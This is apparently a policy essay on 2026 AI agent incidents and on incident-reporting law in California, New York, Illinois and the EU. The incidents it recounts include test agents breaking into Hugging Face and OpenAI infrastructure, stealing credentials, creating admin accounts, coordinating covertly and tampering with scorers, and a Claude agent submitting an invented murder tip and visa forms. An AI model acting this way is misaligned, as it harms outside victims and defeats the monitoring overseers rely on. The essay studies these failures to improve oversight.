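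The alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems. Agents in ExploitGym were now breaking into the company's cloud infrastructure. Some of them, running on a different model, had regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents left behind. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security tool that detected them.

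On 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories agents had used to pass messages and removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among files agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two while dealing with its own break-in, and its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's server, which was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. It is less clear whether the law required a report, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the activity.

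Stopping the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work on that family of research models had ended. OpenAI stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives on 25 July, then found one more version from the family and shut it down on 29 July. Anyone who relied on the staff report would have believed the shutdown was complete six days before it was.

### OpenAI's plan and its critics

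OpenAI concluded that agents' behaviour can take forms that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is centralising its incident response and adding a protocol for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what developers intended. The protocol will

- set triggers by severity for signs such as attempts to get round a boundary, or unauthorised coordination between agents
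- send automatic alerts and employees' reports through a common escalation process
- specify which teams must take part in a response
- settle who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

The triggers are the most useful part because what staff saw in late May and on 27 June would have met them. OpenAI is also building a tool to halt tests by type, which might have shortened the five and a half hours on 19 July.

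The company's new rule requires a pause unless staff can disprove an alert within 30 minutes. It could have changed the outcome in June, because that alert was true. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, so it would have applied only if someone had rated the network scan as one of them.

OpenAI also says its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, although OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. The staff had much more warning than that, because they had known about the message board for two weeks when the attack on Hugging Face began.

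Critics found the diagnosis too narrow. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel publicised the findings by describing the groups on the message board as AI "civilizations", other critics replied that this distracted people from OpenAI's responsibility for its agents and from its lax security and monitoring (Fortune, 2026).

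The first criticism is only partly fair, because OpenAI's plan includes changes to how it trains models as well as stronger barriers. The second is more convincing. OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It has good evidence about the tasks: no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198. But OpenAI's list of causes leaves out the decisions to carry on in May and June and to restart in July. OpenAI says its report focuses on technical lessons and that it is reviewing its handling of such incidents separately. It also concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

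METR's findings also suggest a more serious problem than cheating. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online, but METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and that it grew out of a larger effort to deceive or tamper with that scorer. A company can deal with stolen answers by hiding them better, but agents that tamper with the scoring are attacking the evidence people would use to grade an incident. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents succeeded in falsifying something, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

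Executives acted once they knew about incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents, as OpenAI had done for two weeks. Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at the time. Both had already disclosed incidents, so the pauses are weak evidence of how executives would respond to an incident that only they knew about. Still, the pauses suggest that OpenAI's main problem was that information did not reach the people who could stop the work.

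### Anthropic's false police tip and visa forms

At Anthropic, the information did not reach anyone for weeks. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour by its Claude models, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting round restrictions on data.

In one test, Anthropic sent its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to random websites to complete tasks. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), at about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July the model filled in a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder, inventing an eyewitness account. The tip entered police records, but the email announcing it went to spam. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it.

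Until then, the information was only in a log and had not reached even the on-call engineer. The instruction not to submit anything destructive left the model to judge what was destructive. Software could have blocked every form outside an approved list, or at least alerted someone when an agent submitted a form to a public authority.

Agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department site, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that agents filed them after practice environments failed to load. Software could have detected the failed page, ended the run and left a note for the team. If Anthropic had found and fixed the cause in May, it would have prevented the 19 applications in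 August.

Headlines tend to give one figure for how long a company took. Dividing it up shows where the time went:

| Incident | Time to detect | Time to decide | Time to notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 8 days, from the first break-in to the alert | 5.5 hours, from the alert to the first stops | About a day after the alert |
| False police tip | 72 days | At most 12 days, from discovery to switching off live internet access in internal tests | At most 11 days after discovery |

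Almost all of the roughly ten days that Tom's Hardware reported for OpenAI therefore passed before detection, so a faster notification procedure would have saved very little time. Anthropic also lost most of its time before detection, but the 11 days after detection matter too. It had informed every agency involved by 9 October and may have wanted to search for similar cases first, but the police did not need the results of that search to remove a false tip from a murder file.

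At least 131 days passed between the first visa application and Anthropic's public report. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the State Department processed none of the forms and that the White House responded by telling AI firms to notify affected parties.

Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the hacking incidents it had disclosed over the summer. That fairly describes the outcome, which was partly due to luck. If the police email had not gone to spam, detectives might have spent time on an invented witness, or questioned someone who fitted the description. This case would rank near the bottom of a scale based only on harm, but at level 3 on one that counts contact with outside computers.

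Anthropic also had a warning before it found the tip. In early September, it reassessed the earlier hacking incidents and found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A model with that tendency shouldn't have access to live websites unless someone checks what it submits.

### When someone else runs the test

Organisations other than developers also test models. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 during an outside alignment evaluation that involved the company Trajectory Labs. Agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, and impersonated staff, but they did not get any private data.

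An incident like this can involve the organisation running the test, the developer of the model and the owner of the website. All three need to agree beforehand who will stop the agents and who will call the owner. Both steps should happen if an agent impersonates a real person, since the owner may otherwise waste hours looking for a human attacker.

Supervision also has to continue through ordinary absences. If only one manager checks an agent's work and that manager goes on leave, the agent keeps running unless someone stops it. The testing company should name a deputy, or have software pause the run when nobody confirms they are supervising it. Requiring confirmation every day would limit any unsupervised period to about a day.

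Government testers have had the same trouble. The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) discloses that agents in a routine hacking test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute gives models open internet access and disables some of their safety filters to learn what they can do, so the people watching a test are one of the few safeguards left.

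### Four kinds of failure

These cases, with two earlier ones, sort into four kinds according to where the information stopped:

| Failure | Examples | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw it | The Hugging Face attack while it was under way; the false police tip for 72 days | Alerts on contact with outside computers; regular searches of old logs |
| Someone saw it but graded it as routine | The 27 June alert; testers' doubts about the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 | Triggers that the first responder cannot waive |
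| Someone graded it as serious but did not pass on what mattered | The July outage, when leaders did not know about the message board; the violent conversations that OpenAI flagged but allegedly did not report before a school shooting | A named recipient for each level; a shared register of earlier sightings |
| Someone passed it on late | Anthropic's notice to the Philadelphia police, up to 11 days after discovery | A deadline that starts at discovery |

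The late-May sighting could belong in either of the middle rows, because the team may have thought it unimportant, or thought it important but told the wrong people.

More monitoring addresses only the first row. Suppose a company sees 80% of serious incidents, grades 80% of those correctly, passes on 80% of the correctly graded ones, and does so in time in 80% of those cases. It handles 41% of serious incidents properly. Perfect monitoring would raise that only to 51%.

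Grading is probably the hardest of the four to fix, because the first responder has to decide with little information and will sometimes be wrong. Fixed triggers help most where the normal count is zero, as with messages between isolated agents or administrator accounts that no employee created. They help much less with activity that may happen every day, such as network scans in a hacking test.

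The first row probably also leaves out some cases. Anthropic learned of its police tip only by going through old logs, and a company that never searches its logs won't find such cases to disclose.

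## What must be reported to governments, and how fast

A company that finds such a case also has to work out whether it must tell a government. In the United States in 2026, it usually did not have to. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that none of the escapes so far clearly met the threshold in state law, and that no federal law clearly requires a report. The public learned of the escapes from independent researchers, the companies themselves, victims and government testers, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

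### The rules side by side

As of early December 2026, California's law and the EU's duty for general-purpose models are in force. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | To whom, and how fast | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
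| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers whose models have a link to the state | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Frontier developers | The same | The state emergency agency and the attorney general, 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule | As in New York |
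| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities, within 2, 10 or 15 days | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, "without undue delay" | The same |
| US federal requests | Developers and testers of advanced agents | Control incidents and near-misses; breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Federal agencies; "immediately", according to the White House | None |

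### Three states, one definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
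3. The developer loses control of the model and somebody dies or is hurt.
4. The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such behaviour don't count.

The theft of a model's weights would therefore not trigger a report if nobody had been hurt yet. Gomez and Machado would have the same theft escalated to other governments at once. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Because the second category requires a single incident, the law also doesn't cover the accumulating harms described earlier.

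The report can be very short. It includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer doesn't have to give a cause or say whether the fault has been fixed. The attorney general can seek a fine only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine if it doesn't.

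New York and Illinois copied the definition almost word for word but shortened the deadline. Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The deadlines also start at different points. In California the 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", and a company that graded an event as routine could argue that it had not discovered one. Under the text before the New York State Senate (2026), the 72 hours can start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same test. Under this test, a regulator could ask what the staff knew,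 however they had graded the event. That would be useful in a case like OpenAI's alert of 27 June, where the responders had most of the facts and still let the test continue.

All three states also let members of the public file reports, so a victim such as Hugging Face could file one. Officials must review developers' reports, but they only "may" review those from the public.

### Europe's two duties

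The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, and for the general-purpose models that many products run on. Both sets of rules use the term "serious incident". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition: an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

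*Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or an infringement that affects people across several countries. Within those limits, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Perhaps the limit is longer for deaths than for disrupted infrastructure because the cause of a death often takes time to establish.

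The first report is allowed to be incomplete, which helps because companies often delay reporting until they have finished investigating. Fischer and Presta recount that after one of its agents breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI waited a month to inform the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

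Article 73 also protects evidence. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later search for causes. A company that needs to alter a faulty model to investigate it should therefore send a short report first. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and must tell the European Commission about the incident immediately, whether or not it acts.

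Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in practice it will probably start in December 2027. The clause of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that sets new dates doesn't name Article 73, but it postpones the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it can hardly operate before then. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the fines in the table and adds that authorities may restrict or withdraw a product.

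The rule for general-purpose models already applies. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk", the most powerful ones, to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for these reports. Signatories promise a first report within 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The 5-day category matters most for the incidents of 2026, because the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches.

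### The federal route in Washington

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the false visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers that they must report such incidents at once and repair any damage promptly. Hoefer (2026) recounts the demand and what followed in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices, which included channels for sharing control incidents and near-misses with all three agencies.

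The White House said "must", but no statute requires companies to report. A company that stays silent would be taking a political risk, which may be enough to persuade a firm that wants federal contracts to report. The two efforts also cover different events. The task force is interested in jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules, but a jailbreak is not a control incident because somebody told the model to misbehave.

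State law could give the federal practices more force. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer may then choose to follow the federal document, but would violate California law if it failed to meet those standards. New York and Illinois have similar clauses, though Illinois also requires the federal document to mandate independent audits. Voluntary guidance with no fixed deadline would be hard to call equivalent to any of the three states' standards.

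Congress could create a duty to report directly. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight, independent evaluation and reporting, with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the discussion draft became a bill in only seven weeks.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

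The US also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, alongside a wider dialogue, after a summit in September 2026, as Axios reported. Neither government appears to have published which incidents the channel covers, how soon one must tell the other, or whether anyone has used it.

Such a channel would be most useful when one country can see a danger that the other has to deal with, such as an agent that has copied itself onto foreign servers. The receiving government would need to know quickly that the activity came from a runaway system and not from a deliberate attack. The channel therefore depends on companies reporting incidents to their own governments. The attack on Hugging Face came from an American company's test, but for nine days nobody at the company realized this, so no government could have explained it to another. Each side also has a reason to withhold information, since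 a candid account of an escape reveals how capable its models are and how well it can control them.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

GovAI notes that California officials said the break-in fell below the state's mandatory threshold. The law's wording readily explains this for three of the four categories. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the first and third. The second covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, such as this one, but the damage would have had to exceed $1 billion.

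It is less clear whether the fourth category applies, because it requires no injury. Agents had taken control of a server that formed part of the barrier around them, and METR traced the attack to an effort to deceive or tamper with the test's scorer. The law excludes deception within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but that exclusion may not apply because OpenAI designed its test to draw out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The law also requires "materially increased catastrophic risk", but it doesn't say how to measure the increase, and the developer is the first to judge it. If the developer decides that the risk rose only slightly, it files no report for the state to check.

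The event probably would not have to be reported in New York or Illinois either, since they use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not apply.

OpenAI notified the EU, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026) conclude that this incident had to be reported but future ones may not have to be. Fischer and Presta think the incident arguably falls outside the definition of a reportable incident, because the attack caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property.

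The property clause seems to offer the best argument for reporting. The agents took credentials and private code, which could well be serious harm if property includes a firm's data and the security of its servers. The argument is much weaker if property harm means only that something was broken or lost, since Hugging Face still had its code. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance isn't binding.

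A second hurdle is that the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and an unreleased model carried out most of this attack. OpenAI is a provider of other models, which may be enough for the reporting duty to apply. A company that had not signed the code of practice could more easily keep a future break-in quiet if it involved only an unreleased model. A break-in in which the agents took nothing would also be easier to keep quiet.

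The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. The case may eventually produce an official answer on the definition, which would be more useful to the next company than either legal opinion.

### Reporting what nearly happened

GovAI's first proposal is to make near-misses reportable, and its second is to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) already includes near-misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, in its working definition of an incident.

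California also plans to cut its 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours, as part of a larger package that belongs in the discussion of stop orders. OpenAI's alert of 27 June shows how the two changes would interact. By then, responders knew that agents in separate runs were exchanging messages and had found a way into the network. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

| Rule, if it had applied to OpenAI on 27 June | Latest date for a report |
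|---|---|
| California's present definition | None due |
| Near-misses reportable within 15 days | 12 July, a day after the attack began |
| Near-misses reportable within 72 hours | 30 June |
| Near-misses reportable within 48 hours | 29 June |

Together, a shorter deadline and a wider definition could have given an outside official the facts eleven or twelve days before the attack. A shorter deadline alone would have achieved nothing, and a wider definition with the old deadline would have allowed a report that came too late. Even the earlier report might not have stopped the attack, because the official would have needed the expertise to see why the message board was important, and OpenAI's own staff had the board in front of them and missed this. But a legal definition would at least have forced the responders to ask whether they were looking at a near-miss, instead of whether to stop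 the test.

A near-miss rule could produce more reports than regulators can read. In the earlier example, a company's monitor produced about 1,009 alerts a day. If five companies reported every such alert because it could have led to harm, regulators would receive 1.8 million reports a year. If each company reported only the 8 a day that its staff confirmed, the total would be 14,600, which eight full-time officials could read at an hour each. A near-miss rule is therefore workable if it applies only after the company's own checks, but then it again relies on those checks. The federal definition, with its "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk", is a better starting point than anything that could have caused harm.

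Companies could also report minor near-misses in batches. Large developers in California already give the emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Adding a count of near-misses by type would take little extra work and might reveal patterns that can't be seen in any single report.

GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. A victim that can't identify its attacker, as Hugging Face at first could not, can't tell a regulator whom to call. GovAI also proposes rules on which data developers must keep, plans to fix each failure with follow-up by the authorities, and a way to share lessons across the industry. GovAI notes that even the EU doesn't currently require developers to share those lessons routinely. The EU also doesn't require independent investigations, which GovAI recommends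 for both serious incidents and serious near-misses.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, think New York's law is wrong to use a threshold based on training compute, because an agent's danger depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. Developers of open-weight models also can't observe most incidents, because other people run the models. Matias and Zhang would therefore extend reporting along the whole supply chain, including to the hospital or travel firm where a fault first appears, although many such firms have nobody who would recognise it.

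Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that California's law exists largely to produce evidence about AI risks. They say the state still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The definition is too narrow by that standard, because the most instructive AI incident of the year fell outside it.

### Reports that can be used against their authors

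A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. A more candid report is therefore more useful to them as well.

A company can sometimes save money by not reporting an incident. Suppose that reporting raises the chance of a lawsuit costing $50 million by five percentage points, which costs the company $2.5 million on average. California's fine for failing to report is at most $1 million for that violation, so not reporting is cheaper even if the state is certain to find out. The EU can fine a company with €20 billion in turnover up to €600 million. Even a 1% chance of the full fine would cost €6 million on average, which is enough to make reporting the cheaper choice. These figures leave out the damage to a company's reputation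 when someone else reveals an incident it hid, which may well be larger than either fine.

The states have chosen confidentiality as the remedy. All three exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so a journalist or competitor can't get them that way. A lawyer who knows the exemption's limits will still edit a report carefully, because officials may pass it to other parts of government and the exemption doesn't by its terms stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy. Lawyers have a further reason for care in Illinois, where each report goes to the attorney general as well as the emergency agency, and only the attorney general can seek the fine for failing to report.

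Confidentiality also limits what other companies can learn from incident reports. California's emergency office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, in a yearly report from January 2027. That may be enough to show legislators a trend, but it won't tell an engineer at another company that her package server has the same weakness.

The EU offers a narrower protection. According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That helps in court but does not prevent an investigation, as OpenAI's experience shows.

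A safe harbour would go further by shielding a company from liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed this in 2024, together with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and GovAI now suggests a pilot. A company might report a reckless decision to escape the consequences, so the protection should cover the report and not the conduct. A victim could still sue and obtain the original logs, but could not use the company's own analysis of its mistakes as evidence. A report filed late, or with important facts missing, should lose the protection. In the earlier calculation, if a safe harbour removed four-fifths of the added legal risk, reporting would cost $500,000 on average, which is less than California's maximum fine.

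Protecting employees who speak up can also help governments learn about incidents that a company is reluctant to report. California forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff who work on critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, but they only have to share these disclosures with directors and officers once a quarter. If an OpenAI engineer had used such a channel on 27 June, the company could lawfully have waited until September to tell the board. The legal protection is also weakest for near-misses, because an engineer who has seen an odd message board may not have reasonable cause to believe that 50 people could die.

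Even an honest company may report incorrect facts if its models mislead it. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the scoring of their own tests. Reports should therefore distinguish between logs the agents could not reach and what the agents wrote about themselves.

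### What aviation did about near-misses

Aviation faced the same conflict fifty years ago. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

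The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to run the scheme, which it has done since 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to a public database. The FAA doesn't use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else.

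The scheme offers pilots something in return for candour and sends their reports to NASA, which can't punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examined nine cases of reporting in safety-critical industries, also treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as central to the design. Of the three agencies behind the October guidance, NIST is most like NASA, because it writes standards and doesn't prosecute anyone. But in Illinois, one of the two recipients is the attorney general, who can sue large developers for breaking the law.

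Aviation also keeps its mandatory and voluntary systems apart. Airlines must report accidents, and the promise of leniency doesn't cover accidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a similar system for AI, with mandatory reports for listed incidents, a voluntary channel for others and a third channel for the public. AI rules could require companies to report serious incidents quickly to a regulator, and protect those that report near-misses to a different body. Cases involving both would be awkward. A company that discovers a break-in two weeks after its agents found the open route has both an incident and an old near-miss, and it shouldn't be able to gain immunity for the break-in by reporting the near-miss.

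The comparison with aviation only partly holds. A pilot has a personal reason to report a danger, because she will fly that approach again, and a controller or another crew may have seen her mistake anyway. An AI company is often the only witness to its own near-misses. Anonymity is also much weaker with a few frontier developers than with hundreds of thousands of pilots. If only five companies could have filed a report, a random guess has a one-in-five chance of being right, and a mention of the test or the server software would probably identify the company. AI reporting therefore can't rely on anonymity, and has to protect whoever files a report by limiting what anyone may do with it.

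## Outside investigators and auditors

Most of these rules give a government only the company's own account of an incident. Someone has to check that account against the logs, the staff's recollections and the model, and that person shouldn't depend on the company for a salary or shares.

Outsiders can do five jobs before, during and after an incident. The table gives the usual arrangements in late 2026, though contracts vary considerably.

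| Job | Access it takes | Who pays | Who sees the result | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model | The model, sometimes with its filters off | Taxpayers, donors or the developer | The developer, sometimes the public | The developer may add safeguards or delay release |
| Audit safety procedures | Internal records and staff | Usually the developer | The developer, and others if it agrees | The auditor lists what to correct |
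| Work inside the company | Internal data, much as an employee has it | Donors or the developer | The developer, then the public with parts removed | The team objects internally and may say so in public |
| Investigate an incident | Logs, the model and the people who responded | Donors, the developer or taxpayers | The developer, then the public with parts removed | Bad publicity; regulators or victims may use the findings |
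| Verify a fix | The repaired system and permission to attack it | Usually the developer | Whoever approves the restart | The restart waits, if the company's rules require it |

Of these outsiders, only a team working inside the company is likely to be present during an incident. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company should take in such a team. It would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The quoted passage doesn't name anyone who would receive the incident reports. An embedded evaluator's contract should specify whether she can call the company board's safety committee, or a government, without asking permission. If an evaluator had seen the message board at OpenAI in June, she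 would have needed to know this.

### Government institutes and private evaluators

The US government's AI testing centre at NIST and Britain's AI Security Institute have mostly tested models by agreement with developers. A developer gives them a model, often before release, and they tell the developer what they find. Because taxpayers fund them, they don't risk losing a client over a harsh finding. Unlike private testers, they can also use classified knowledge about weapons. But neither is a regulator, and a developer that dislikes their findings can stop cooperating.

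Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office may demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses risks the fines described earlier. The office's powers are least certain over unreleased models.

Private evaluators depend on the access a company grants them. METR is a nonprofit that takes no payment from developers for these assessments, while CrowdStrike is a commercial firm that OpenAI engaged. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. California plans to recognise a third kind of body, the independent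 verification organisation, but hasn't yet written the criteria for choosing one.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, METR and Redwood Research agreed terms with OpenAI for their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. They would answer seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and added a question about whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour.

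The terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. They also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. So the investigators had no mandate to ask why staff who saw the message board in May and June let the work continue, which is the most important question for designing an escalation structure.

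Access to evidence improved as the work went on. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for known signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in its drafts, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board, including some from the first set. The team checked this larger set by tracing 100 random messages back to their authors, and concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

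Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, later said that the team's understanding of the whole incident "shifted greatly" on the final visit. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the published account would probably have been wrong in important ways, and nobody outside could have known.

The investigators could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Although this was a sensible precaution, it meant the investigators could describe what the model had done but not test what caused it. They also couldn't take data directly from OpenAI's systems, but they could request more, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

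They had far too much to read, because many of the 1,300 or so transcripts ran to several million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Even a transcript of one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working twelve hours a day for six days could have read four transcripts of that length.

The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the attacking agents had also run on. The team's agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which contained serious mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. A third described how an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR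 could not rule out that Sol had lied in some of its analysis. A future team could recheck a sample of the work using a different company's open-weight model, running on a machine in the same building.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The private version had over a hundred verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR said it had marked every other redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

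In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI for inviting outside investigators, but object that the company chose them and decided what they saw. They think the arrangement would be poor even if every limit had an innocent explanation. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, agreed that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies volunteering for such inquiries.

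The critics are right that OpenAI held the power, but it let the investigators publish a finding that contradicted it on an important point, the motive for the attack. The terms damaged the investigation more by excluding some questions than by changing the answers.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more time at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

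They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. One benchmark index gave 1.9. Other analyses of it gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

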